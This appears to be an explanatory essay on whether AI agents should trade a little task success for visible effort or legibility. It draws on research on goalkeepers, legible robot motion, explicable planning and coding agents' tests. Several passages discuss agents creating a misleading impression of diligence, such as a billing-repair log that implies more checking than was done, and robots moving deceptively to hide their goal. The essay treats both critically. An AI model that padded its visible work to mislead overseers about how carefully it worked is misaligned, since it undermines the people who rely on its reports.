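# Should AI agents take visibly effortful actions that are slightly worse in expectation?

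## The question and a worked case

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task for someone by choosing its own steps, such as edits to a program or movements of a robot arm. The person it works for rarely sees everything it does. An observer is a person who watches an agent or reads its record and decides how far to rely on it. Observers have to judge by what they can see, such as how long the agent took, how it moved, which checks it ran and what reasoning it wrote down. Visible effort means any of these things that an observer may take as a sign of care.

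An AI agent can often make its effort more visible by accepting a slightly lower chance of success. The action most likely to succeed may look abrupt or careless, while a slightly less reliable one makes the agent's purpose or diligence plain. Roboticists, psychologists and economists have studied versions of this choice, and it now arises for software agents that write code and keep a record of their own work. A well-known study of people facing the same choice looks at football.

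### Goalkeepers who dive

In a penalty kick, one player shoots from 11 metres with only the goalkeeper to beat. The ball arrives in about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the keeper has to choose whether to dive left, dive right or stay in the centre at about the same time as the kicker chooses a direction. For *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers* (2007), Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues collected 311 penalties from top leagues and championships and asked three judges to code each one from video. The researchers dropped 18 kicks that missed the goal and 7 on which the judges disagreed too much, which left 286.

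| Keeper's choice | Times chosen | Saves | Save rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dive left | 141 | 20 | 14.2% |
| Dive right | 127 | 16 | 12.6% |
| Stay in the centre | 18 | 6 | 33.3% |

Keepers dived on 93.7% of the kicks, although on these figures they were more than twice as likely to stop the shot if they stayed put. To explain this, Bar-Eli and colleagues used norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, a bad outcome feels worse when people can easily imagine a better one, and that is easier when the person did something unusual. Almost all keepers dive, so one who dives the wrong way seems unlucky, whereas one who stands still and concedes looks as if they did nothing.

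The researchers then surveyed 32 top goalkeepers in Israel, and 25 of them regarded diving as more normal than staying. The keepers also rated how bad they would feel after each kind of conceded goal. Seventeen gave every kind the same rating, which for fifteen of them was the worst possible. Of the other fifteen, eleven would feel worse after staying and four after diving. This split fits the explanation but falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

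A more serious problem with the conclusion that keepers dive too much is that Bar-Eli and colleagues calculated the best choice against the kicks players currently take. They acknowledged that kickers would aim at the sides if keepers always stayed in the centre. Berger and Hammer (2007), in *Die doppelte Kontingenz von Elfmeterschüssen*, analysed 1,043 German Bundesliga penalties as a game in which each player anticipates the other, and found that keepers act almost optimally. *Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) extended that criticism to Bar-Eli and colleagues' own data and called diving a useful rule of thumb. *Stop Guessing* (2025) found that the best policy also depends on the individual keeper's physical abilities. Pooled save rates hide these differences. The 33% save rate for staying in the centre also comes from only 18 kicks, and two fewer saves would have cut it to 22%.

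So the goalkeepers illustrate the choice better than they prove that anyone makes it badly. Penalty-takers may be the cleaner example. Uribe, Sanders and colleagues, in *Do Behavioral Considerations Cloud Penalty-Kick Location Optimization in Professional Soccer*, found that kickers shy away from shots that risk missing the goal entirely, even where those shots offer a better chance of scoring. The study covered 536 kicks in European club competitions, and University of Reading's *Penalty-takers prioritise perception, winning study suggests* (2025) gives the size of the trade: for every 100 penalties, the safer aim puts three more shots on target and costs one goal. For the team a miss and a save are the same result, but for the kicker a miss looks like a blunder. (The data cover where players aim; that they do so to look credible is the researchers' inference.)

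### Task value and total value

The expected value of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An action that yields 100 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 90. Bar-Eli and colleagues start from the classical economic account, in which a person should choose based on the outcomes and their probabilities, regardless of how the outcomes come about.

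That rule doesn't tell anyone to ignore observers, however. What an observer does after seeing the action is an outcome as well, and it can be worth something. It helps to keep two sums apart. Task value is the expected worth of an action's direct result, leaving out its effect on the observer. Total value adds the observer's part:

*total value = task value + expected worth of what the observer does in response*

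The action with the lower task value therefore has the higher total value exactly when the gain from the observer's response exceeds the loss on the task.

"Slightly worse in expectation" then has two readings. It may mean worse in task value only, in which case choosing the action can be sensible because the observer's response can make its total value higher. Or it may mean worse in total value, which includes the observer's response, and then a defence of the action would have to appeal to something other than expected value. Much of the apparent paradox in the title question comes from confusing the two readings.

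A formal result underlies the first reading. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a human who knows what they want and a robot that has to infer it, partly by watching the human. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants. The paper proves that a human who acts as if no robot were there does not, in general, do as well as one who allows for what the robot will learn. The human may do better by accepting less reward on one action to give the robot more information.

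In one of their examples, a human makes two items in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. The human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. The robot knows only that the two values add up to 1, and it treats every split as equally likely.

- Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that assumes this was simply the human's best choice learns only that paperclips are worth more than staples. Its average guess for a paperclip is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are really worth 46.8.
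- If the human makes one of each, worth 1.00, the same robot concludes that the human is indifferent. It makes 50 of each, worth 50.

The human gives up 0.04 on the first action and gains 3.2 on the second. In this example a person demonstrates and a machine watches, but the arithmetic is the same if the roles are reversed. The assumption that both sides want the same thing may not carry over. A goalkeeper who dives to protect their reputation gains something that the team does not. For an AI agent, total value here means value to the people it works for, so praise that benefits only the agent or its seller does not count.

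Showing doesn't always make the result worse, either. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, had people cross a grid of coloured tiles, some safe and some that lost them points. Participants who knew that another person would learn from their path revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for those only doing the task. The two groups won about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles lost no points. The hard cases are those where showing uses up something the task needs.

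### The billing repair

Suppose an agent has limited time to repair a fault in a company's billing program and can spend it in two ways. In the quiet option, it runs only the checks relevant to the fault, and the repair is right 96% of the time. In the visible option, it also runs routine tests that produce a long log. This leaves less time for a useful check, so the repair is right 95% of the time. A correct repair is worth 100 and a wrong one 0.

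| | Chance of a correct repair | Task value |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet option | 96% | 96 |
| Visible option | 95% | 95 |

The visible option loses one point of task value, so its total value is higher only if the log improves the owner's response by more than one point on average, for instance by saving the owner some rechecking. If the log led to a response worth 20 points more in one case out of ten and changed nothing in the other nine, it would add an average of 2 points, and the visible option would total 97 to the quiet option's 96. If it did so in only one case out of fifty, it would add 0.4 points, and the quiet option would have the higher total.

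The case is invented, but real coding agents differ in how much visible testing they do. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,000 runs of six language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files on 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8% of all tasks. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. A weaker model might need its tests more, so this comparison alone is poor evidence of whether the tests help. Chen and colleagues therefore also ran GPT-5.2 with an instruction to write at least one new test file. It solved 359 of the 500 tasks, the same number as before, and used 19.8% more output tokens (the units of text a model produces).

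This is a fair real-world counterpart to the log, with two cautions. First, the totals are equal because 27 tasks went from unsolved to solved and 27 went the other way, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 percentage points worse to 2.8 better. A study of this size could not reliably detect a one-point loss, as in the billing case, or a one-point gain. Second, the test files served a practical purpose. The agents seem to have used them largely to see what the program was doing, since statements that print a value outnumbered statements that check one in the five models that wrote enough test files to compare. An observer who counts test files and assumes that each is full of checks would still overestimate how much checking the agents did.

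### What an action can show

"Showing effort" runs together four things that an observer might want to know.

One is the agent's goal. A robot arm can make its goal clear early by exaggerating its path towards one object and away from another, which roboticists call legible motion. In the billing case, a single line naming the fault would make the agent's goal clear.

Competence is how likely the agent is to succeed, and it can vary independently of the goal. Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018), in *Expressing Robot Incapability*, designed motions for robots that cannot do a task, so that people can tell both what the robot is attempting and why it fails. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, varied competence separately from how easy the goal was to guess. Sixty people each supervised a robot arm through 64 placements.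 The arm was on course to succeed in either 25% or 75% of them, and its path made the target either easier or harder to guess. Participants tended to withhold needed corrections when the arm mostly failed, and were more prone to give needless ones when it mostly succeeded. The researchers had predicted the reverse, which is some reason not to assume that observers will respond to a signal as its designer hopes.

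Care means guarding against the mistakes that matter. Ho and colleagues give the example of a cook who makes sure a learner sees them wash their hands after handling raw chicken. The washing is useful in itself, and showing it to the learner draws attention to a particular danger. A robot can also move in ways that suggest caution. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) presents motions such as pausing, retreating and probing, designed to express states that include confidence and hesitance. But hesitance isn't quite care, because an agent can be unsure and still skip the check that would resolve its uncertainty.

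The billing log also shows how much work the agent did, in minutes, steps or lines of output, and it shows this more clearly than anything else. An owner could learn as much about the goal from one line. The amount of work is also poor evidence of competence, since the agent that produces the longer log is right slightly less often. An owner who infers care from the log's length is wrong here, because the agent gave up a useful check to make the log longer.

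### The argument for the visible option

A defender of the log can still make a reasonable case. It needs four premises, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. Observers judge agents by what they can see. The owner of the billing program can't look up the agent's 95% or 96% anywhere and has to rely on the record and the repaired code. But an owner who can simply wait for the next batch of invoices will have the result itself, and then the log hardly matters.

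2. Visible effort changes how observers respond. The owner who sees a long log may approve the repair sooner, or hand the agent a larger job next time. Routine tests cost a machine very little, however, so an owner who knows this may give the log no weight or never open it.

3. That change in response is worth more than the loss on the task, which here is one point. The trouble is that the agent can produce the same log for a wrong repair as for a right one, and extra confidence in a wrong repair does harm.

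4. The display does not wrongly mislead. Yet every line of the log can be true and the owner can still come away believing that the agent checked the repair more thoroughly than it otherwise would have, when in fact it checked it less.

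## Robot motion that makes the goal clear

Legible motion is probably the best-understood case of an agent giving up some task value to help an observer. Roboticists have worked out mathematically when bending a robot arm's path should help an observer, and they have tested the idea with people.

People also exaggerate their movements to make their goals clear. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, give the example of a volleyball player who exaggerates a pass so that a teammate can tell early whether it will go left or right. In their theory, the player weighs the awkwardness of the movement against the pair's chance of success. In an earlier experiment, they found that a person who knows the goal stops exaggerating once the partner is less uncertain. *Joint Action*, a review of research on how people coordinate, describes leaders who lifted their hands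 higher than necessary so that followers could recognise the target.

### Two inferences in opposite directions

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated two properties that roboticists had often treated as one. An observer who sees a hand set off across a table and guesses what it will pick up is inferring a goal from part of a path. An observer who already knows the goal, and pictures how the hand will get there, is inferring a path from a goal. Legible motion makes the guess about the goal fast, confident and correct. Predictable motion matches the path the observer pictured. (Explicable plans, which make sense under the observer's own model of the agent and its task, apply a similar idea to whole plans.)

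Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this with handwriting. People write clearly when someone else has to read it, but a friend who opened their diary would expect their usual scrawl.

Both properties depend on what the observer expects. Dragan and Srinivasa assume that observers expect a robot to be efficient, and they represent inefficiency by a cost C. In their main examples C is half the squared speed, added up over the whole movement. For a movement of fixed duration, a straight line at constant speed has the lowest cost. Predictability then falls exponentially as cost rises:

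*predictability of a path = exp(−C)*

Legibility takes a few more steps.

1. The observer considers every path possible, but finds a path exponentially less likely the more it costs.
2. For each candidate goal, the observer works out the cheapest complete path that begins with the movement seen so far, and compares it with the cheapest path from the start. The difference is the extra cost for that goal. It is zero if the movement so far lies on the best route there.
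3. Bayes' rule turns the extra costs into probabilities. The prior is how likely the observer thought each goal before the robot moved.

*probability of a goal = prior × exp(−extra cost for that goal), divided by the sum of the same quantity over all goals*

4. The legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal during the movement, with early moments counting for more. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest using the time remaining as the weight.

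*legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × (T − t) dt ÷ ∫ (T − t) dt*

Here T is the duration of the movement. The weighting matters because any path that reaches the goal reveals it by the end, when the information is no longer much use.

### Two cups

Suppose a robot is reaching for a blue cup next to a red one, and an observer initially thinks either cup is equally likely to be the goal. Halfway along the direct path to the blue cup, the robot has moved exactly as it would to reach the blue cup efficiently, and almost as it would to reach the red one efficiently. A path that curves away from the red cup is less efficient than the direct path for reaching either cup, but the loss of efficiency is much greater for the red one.

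| Halfway along | Extra cost, blue cup | Extra cost, red cup | Confidence in the blue cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 0 | 0.2 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.819) = 0.55 |
| Curved path | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.741 ÷ (0.741 + 0.183) = 0.80 |

The curve adds 0.3 to the robot's cost and raises the observer's confidence from 0.55 to 0.80. With equal priors, confidence depends only on the gap between the two extra costs, which the curve widens from 0.2 to 1.4.

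The score is a time-weighted average of the observer's confidence, with earlier readings counting more. Suppose the movement lasts four seconds and the readings after one, two and three seconds have weights of 3, 2 and 1. If the readings are 0.51, 0.55 and 0.75 on the direct path, that path scores 0.56. If they are 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 on the curved path, it scores 0.75.

Whether the curved path is worth the extra 0.3 depends on what the observer does with the information. Halfway along either path, the blue cup is the more likely target, so a person forced to guess then would choose it both times. The curved path helps when people wait until they are fairly sure before acting. Someone who starts to help at 75% confidence would have started by the halfway point of the curved path but not of the direct one. In the terms used for the billing repair, the curved path has the higher total value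 if that earlier start is worth more than 0.3, in the units used to score the paths.

The benefit of the curve also depends on the observer's prior. If the observer already gave the blue cup an 80% chance, perhaps because someone had mentioned it, the direct path alone would raise that to 83%. The curve would then add 11 percentage points instead of 25, for the same loss of efficiency.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction between legible and predictable motion with 432 people recruited online, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm. Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected before rating how well the video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that gave earlier correct answers higher scores, legible paths averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73; random guessing would average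 2.5. Participants rated the predictable paths as closer to what they expected, by 0.8 points out of 7. Both effects were small, each explaining about 2% of the variation.

People also didn't expect HERB's predictable path any more than its legible one. When the researchers asked five more people how HERB would reach for the object, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was so big that it would swing wide to avoid knocking over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The calculation depends on what the observer assumes the robot is trying to minimize, and most people may not share a single assumption about an unfamiliar machine.

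### How far to exaggerate

The legibility score does not limit how far the path can bend. Dragan and Srinivasa prove in *Generating Legible Motion* that, in a simple case with two goals, moving the path further from the wrong goal always raises the score. An optimiser that keeps running can therefore make the path arbitrarily strange.

The fault is that the model of the observer only compares the cups with each other. Suppose a wild swing has an extra cost of 20 for the blue cup and 25 for the red. Neither cup sensibly explains the swing, yet the formula gives the blue one a probability of 99%, whereas a real person would start to wonder whether the arm was broken.

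Dragan and Srinivasa address this by maximising legibility only among paths whose cost C is at most a cap, β. They call this set of paths a trust region because it is where they trust their model of the observer. They tested seven versions of a dot's path, ranging from the direct path to one with a cap of 320, and got 297 usable responses from people who each saw one version. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was easier to read than the direct path, and the average score peaked with a cap of 40.

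Above 40 the researchers expected the score to fall, and it didn't do so significantly. But people who saw the most exaggerated path tended either to guess at once or to wait until the end, which suggested that the middle of the movement confused them. So the researchers showed 90 people only the first half and asked for a guess. Participants were more confident and more often right with a cap of 40 than with the direct path or a cap of 320. With the cap of 320, they were also much more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. (Both papers print the p-value for confidence at 40 against 320 as 0.45, but the t-statistic beside it, 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom, fits a value below 0.05.)

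The figure of 40 applies to one dot in one scene. Dragan and Srinivasa leave open how a robot should find the right cap for a new person or place, although they suggest learning it from the user or setting it by how ambiguous the scene is. Sometimes the most legible path is the direct one, with no exaggeration. If the target is the middle one of three objects, for example, a bend in either direction points toward a neighbour.

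### Making tea with a robot

Watching a video isn't the same as working with a robot. For Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, 18 people filled tea orders together with a real one. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which and fetch the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins. Each participant did this with three kinds of motion, in an order that varied between participants:

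- Functional motion reached the cup without hitting anything, along whatever path a randomised planner had found.
- Predictable motion went directly to the cup.
- Legible motion exaggerated the path to show which cup was the target.

Each round had four orders. The third was the main test because its cups stood close together and the participant didn't know which cup came next.

The main measure was coordination time, from the robot's first movement until the participant identified the right cup. It was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with legible motion. Coordination took by far the longest with functional motion, but that comparison was rather harsh because the researchers had picked the least legible path from a small set that the planner produced. On the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible motion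 had no advantage over predictable motion.

The time participants took to finish their part of the order is less conclusive. Fifteen of the 18 finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Some people guessed the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot. The robot was also generally slower than the human, so the order would not usually have been completed any sooner if the human had started earlier. And because Dragan and colleagues gave every path the same duration, the detour added no time. The experiment is good evidence that people read legible motion faster, but it did not test whether that is worth a slower robot.

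Participants rated functional motion lowest on every scale, including fluency, trust and comfort. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, but not significantly. The difference was clearer when the researchers asked participants directly which motion was fastest, which was easiest and which they preferred. Twelve of the 18 preferred legible motion.

Participants also rated legible motion as at least as predictable as direct motion, and some called it "direct" or "efficient", although it was neither. Dragan and colleagues suspected that participants were rationalising by assuming they would have expected the motion that helped them. The researchers then asked 16 people to compare the motions online, without having to guess a cup, and about 70% chose the direct path as the one they had expected. If this explanation is right, people who benefit from a detour may not notice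 it, and their ratings will understate its drawbacks.

### Putting a weight on clarity

A cap limits how much efficiency a robot may give up to make its goal clear. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead weighs clarity against efficiency, for robot arms that help people with motor impairments. The user steers with a joystick while the robot infers which object they want and assists, an arrangement known as shared autonomy. If a tissue and a cup lie in almost the same direction, efficient help towards the tissue looks just like help towards the cup. The user can't tell whether the robot has inferred the right object, and so keeps steering.

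At each moment the robot chooses the step with the highest value of:

*λ × legibility + task performance*

Task performance is minus the distance that would remain to the object the robot predicts the user wants. Legibility is the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities: that a person heading for that object would make this step, and that a person heading for the most easily confused alternative would. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much distance the robot will give up for clarity. At λ = 0, it always takes the most efficient step. If an angled step ends 0.3 units further from the object than a direct step but scores 0.8 higher on legibility, the robot takes the angled step once λ exceeds 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375.

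Liu and colleagues first tried three weights with 20 people in a simulation where two targets were very close together. They paused each trial halfway to ask participants whether the robot had understood the user's intention and which target it had inferred.

| | λ = 0 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User thought the robot had understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| User named the target the robot had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
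| Intuitiveness, out of 10 | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Quality of collaboration, out of 10 | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without the legibility term, users named the target correctly only slightly more than half the time. A weight of 5 removed nearly all of that confusion, and raising it to 10 helped only a little more. The motion seemed more intuitive at 10, but collaboration scores stopped rising, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

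The experiment with a real arm gives the clearest measure of how much time legible help adds. Fifteen people reached for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, with λ set to 0 or 1. (λ weighs clarity against distance, so its value depends on the units and can't be compared between the two experiments.) Legible help lengthened the average trial by 12%, from 9.91 to 11.13 seconds. It also reduced control effort by 27% and raised ratings of collaboration from 5.28 to 8.17 out of 10.

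Control effort here means the average joystick input per time step, and the legible trials had more time steps. Multiplying average input by average duration suggests that total input fell by about 18%. That is still a substantial reduction for a 1.2-second delay, at least for someone who finds a joystick tiring. Liu and colleagues argue, plausibly, that such users would gladly accept the delay, but someone who steers easily and is in a hurry might well not.

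A weighted sum is much like total value, except that λ rewards clarity itself, whether or not anyone still needs it, rather than what the observer's response is worth. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the weight stays the same after the user has understood and let go of the joystick, but the people in Pezzulo and colleagues' earlier experiment stopped exaggerating at about that point.

The amount of clarity to add is still largely tuned by hand. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a generator that can vary legibility smoothly over its whole range, but it has so far been tested only in simulated reaching, without human participants. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises an earlier generator for ignoring how ambiguous the scene is and relying on weights set by hand.

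Liu and colleagues did not test the case where the robot is confident and wrong. Legible motion should help the user notice the mistake sooner. But their robot also takes more control as its confidence rises, so the user might have to work harder to correct it.

### Clear about what?

A robot can make its goal clear without helping people, if what they need to know is something else. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) had 45 people walk up and down a two-metre-wide corridor while a robot came the other way. A person who meets a robot head-on in a corridor can already see which end it is heading for, but needs to know which side it will pass on. The study compared five versions of the robot's controller. One made the robot's destination clear, three made its passing side clear, and one did not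 signal either.

Goyal and colleagues measured how long before their closest approach the two were safely on course to miss each other. This was between 1.16 and 1.63 seconds with the three passing-side versions, 0.28 seconds with no signalling, and 0.08 seconds when the robot signalled its destination. The difference between the last two was not significant. The destination version also got the lowest average rating for competence.

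However, part of the benefit may not come from signalling. The measure depends on both parties' movements, so a robot that swerves early improves its own result even if the walker learns nothing from it. Two of the passing-side versions also adapted to the side the walker seemed to prefer, so they accommodated the walker as well as making their own path clear. The third chose its side at random and still reached 1.22 seconds. That is the best evidence here that the signal itself helps, although this version also did slightly more of the avoiding than the one that did not signal.

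In a second study, 45 other people walked the corridor while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. The two passing-side versions tested still settled encounters earlier (2.35 and 1.78 seconds ahead) than the version with no signal (0.81 seconds ahead). Yet participants' ratings of the three versions did not differ significantly. A signal can evidently help people even if they don't rate the robot higher for it, so a developer who relied on ratings alone might discard a useful signal.

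### What carries over to other agents

Software agents can also make their goals clear through how they move. In *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025) simulated pairs of agents that had to meet at each of six food items on a grid, in an order only the leader knew. A legible leader chose moves that pointed to the next item and no other, even if they were not the quickest. Even counting these detours, teams with a legible leader finished in significantly fewer steps than teams without one on five of the seven grid sizes, and in about the same number on the other two.

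In a second game, in which two hunters chased seven prey, legible leadership cut the average number of steps from about 113 to 90 on the smallest grid but made no difference on the two larger ones. Faria and colleagues suggest that a direct chase on the larger grids leaves the prey less time to bunch together, which makes up for the poorer communication. The followers in both games were also more uniform than HERB's observers and unusually easy to communicate with, since they inferred the leader's goal by a Bayesian calculation much like the one legible behaviour is designed for.

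In the cases where legible motion helps, the observer learns something true and can use it right away. The tea-maker reaches for the right ingredients, and the joystick user lets go. The observer can also soon check what the motion signaled, because the hand reaches one cup or the other within seconds. In the billing repair, the one line naming the fault would help in the same way if the agent wrote it before changing anything, because an owner who saw that it named the wrong fault could step in.

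That line of text also takes almost no effort to produce. A robot arm bends its path partly because the alternatives are awkward. Liu and colleagues point out that a separate display needs extra hardware and divides the user's attention. A software agent that already writes to its owner can state its intent more easily, so it has less reason to accept a lower chance of success just to reveal that intent. The argument for accepting that lower chance is stronger where observers can see only what the agent does, as on Faria and colleagues' grids.

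The same method could also be used to deceive. A robot that maximised the probability an observer assigns to the wrong goal would mislead the observer about its real goal, and Dragan and Srinivasa mention deceptive motion as a possible application.

Legible motion also isn't a sign of diligence. Robots can use motion to signal how much effort a task takes, but the legibility formula has no term for effort or care. When Dragan and Srinivasa put an obstacle in the scene, the optimisation moved the path closer to it than an observer would expect, because that made the goal clearer. An observer might still see a wide swing around the red cup as caution, and one of the five people asked about HERB expected a wide path because a robot would be more careful than a human.

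Observers may see those qualities anyway. In the tea experiment, the researchers had chosen both the cup and the path in advance, but one participant said of the erratic functional motion that "the robot appeared to be searching before selecting a cup". A couple of people rated that version the most intelligent of the three.

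## Doing what the observer expects or explaining the departure

An observer can know an agent's goal and still find its behaviour baffling. If a supervisor sends a robot to the far end of a building and doesn't know that rubble blocks the main corridor, the robot's detour will look like a mistake. Making its goal more obvious wouldn't help, since the supervisor already knows it. The robot can either choose a route that makes sense to the supervisor or take the better route and explain it.

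Much of the research on this choice comes from a group around Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, introduced explicable planning, in which an agent works with two models of its task. One is its own model of what it can do, what each action costs and how things stand at the start. The other is its estimate of what the observer believes about those same things. The agent looks for the plan with the lowest value of:

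*cost(π) + α × dist(π, π′)*

Here π is a plan the agent could carry out, and cost(π) is its cost in the agent's own model. The plan the observer expects is π′, and dist(π, π′) measures how much the two plans differ. The weight α sets how much extra cost the agent will accept to look less odd.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a robot can darken a room by closing the blinds, switching off the lights or breaking the bulbs. If the robot has trouble moving around, breaking the bulbs may take the least effort. Suppose that breaking them takes 2 units of effort and differs by 10 from what people expect, while closing the blinds takes 5 units and doesn't differ at all. If α, the weight given to that difference, exceeds 0.3, the robot closes the blinds, because 2 + 10α is then more than 5.

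### What it costs to conform

The agent has to learn what an observer expects. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, asked 20 licensed drivers to watch a simulated autonomous car and mark whether each of its actions made sense. They used the answers to train a program that predicts how people will judge a plan, based on how far it is from the plan they expect. The researchers then generated plans for 13 new driving problems, and ten people judged them. The plans designed to be explicable scored higher than the most efficient plans on all 13 problems. They were less efficient on seven of the problems and equally efficient on the other six.

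An agent that looks for ways to do what the observer expects can sometimes find one that doesn't reduce task value. In one inexplicable plan, for example, the car changed lanes and then switched on its indicator, while the explicable version switched the indicator on first.

In a second experiment, the plan that a delivery robot rated best was often to carry a drink and an electronic device on the same tray, but people found it more sensible to make two trips. Kulkarni and colleagues describe the lost efficiency of explicable plans as something the agent accepts in order to make sense to people. But they also note that the drink could spill on the device, a risk that the robot's model left out. The observers had good reason to prefer two trips, which may well have been the better plan. The broken light bulbs are a similar case. When a plan surprises people, the agent's model may be wrong,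 and then even a true explanation of the plan doesn't justify going ahead with it.

### A planner that can do both

When the agent's model is right and the observer's is wrong, the agent can keep its best plan and correct the observer. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, built a planner called MEGA that chooses a plan and an explanation together. The explanation is a set of corrections to the observer's model, and once the observer accepts them, the chosen plan must be the best one in that model too. Among the combinations that meet this condition, MEGA picks the one with the lowest value of:

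*|E| + α × (C(π) − C\*)*

E is the explanation, and |E| is the number of corrections in it. C(π) is the cost of the plan in the agent's own model, and C\* is the cost of the lowest-cost plan available. Here α weights the agent's loss rather than the observer's surprise, so raising it has the opposite effect to raising α in Zhang and colleagues' formula. When α is 0, the agent chooses whichever plan needs the least explaining, whatever its cost. When α is high, the agent keeps its lowest-cost plan and explains as much as necessary.

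The main example is a robot that has to take a photograph inside a damaged building. Its human commander is outside with an old map and expects it to use a passage that rubble now blocks, so the robot has to explain something whichever route it takes. The most efficient route goes through a gap that opened when a wall collapsed. To justify it, the robot has to make three corrections to the map: two stretches are newly open, and the expected passage is closed. The other route is closer to what the commander expects and needs only the correction that the expected passage is closed, but the robot has to clear some rubble on the way. The robot clears the rubble when α is low and takes the gap when α is high.

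Chakraborti and colleagues tried this out on 27 people who played the commander in a simulated search. Each saw 12 maps with a plan drawn on them and had to say whether the plan was the best possible. They could ask for an explanation if they weren't sure. The plans had these average costs:

| | Corrections needed | Cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
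| Plan the observer expects | 0 | 16 |

Full conformity nearly tripled the cost of the plan. Compared with the robot's best plan, the compromise saves 1.5 corrections and adds 3 units of cost, while full conformity saves one more correction and adds another 7.5 units. If these averages described a single map, MEGA would choose the plan the observer expects for any α below about 0.13, the compromise between 0.13 and 0.5, and the robot's best plan above 0.5.

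The compromise was less attractive for the commander. Participants asked for an explanation of the compromise plan about as often as they did for the robot's best plan, since both looked wrong on their map. They asked less often when the plan was the one they should have expected, but still asked about a third of the time. The scoring probably encouraged asking. A right answer earned 50 points, a wrong one lost 20 and requesting an explanation lost 5, so asking was worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake was above about 7%. Chakraborti and colleagues also point out that people aren't perfect planners, and may not recognise the best route even on a map they know. The figures for requests are rough, because the paper counts more cases than 27 people with 12 maps each could have produced.

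MEGA can also be slow, because it has to search through possible versions of the observer's model and plan within each one. On standard test problems with two differences between the models, it took between 1 and 45 seconds. With ten differences, it took between 53 seconds and an hour and a half.

### Planning around what the observer believes

Legible, predictable and explicable behaviour all depend on what an observer comes to believe, so a single framework can cover all three. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) extends Miura and Zilberstein's 2021 framework to observers who see only part of what the agent does. At each step the agent receives a reward that can depend on the observer's beliefs as well as on the state of the world, and it chooses actions to maximise the expected total.

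The choice of reward determines the kind of behaviour:

- For legible behaviour, the reward rises as the observer's belief gets closer to the agent's true goal.
- For predictable behaviour, the agent loses reward according to the chance that the observer guesses its next step wrongly.
- For explicable behaviour, the agent loses reward according to the probability the observer gives to the idea that it is acting at random.

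To calculate any of these, the agent needs to know what the observer can see, what the observer thinks the agent is trying to achieve, and how the observer's beliefs change with new evidence. Lepers and colleagues assume an observer who updates by Bayes' rule and expects the agent to be close to efficient. As with HERB, real observers may not fit that assumption.

The computation is hard even when the observer is perfectly known. Lepers and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the number of steps is fixed and the observer is Bayesian. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known method solves all such problems quickly.

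The framework was tested in small simulated mazes where the observer could see only certain squares. The explicable agent did as well on the task as an agent that ignored the observer, so looking sensible did not lower its score. The legible agent kept returning to a visible square to make its goal more obvious. For one goal, its task score fell from −0.11 to −0.18, equivalent to taking roughly 20 moves instead of 12. Another agent, rewarded only for being predictable, never reached its goal. It kept choosing "down" in a hidden part of the maze because the observer kept guessing "down" correctly. Adding a small penalty for every move fixed this.

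These oddities arise because the agent, like Liu and colleagues' robot, is rewarded for clarity itself. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) similarly argues that researchers, including Dragan, had written transparency into the robot's objective, when it ought to follow from solving the whole interaction between robot and human well. Solving the whole interaction would be closer to maximising total value, but it takes even more computation.

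### Written solutions that a weaker checker can follow

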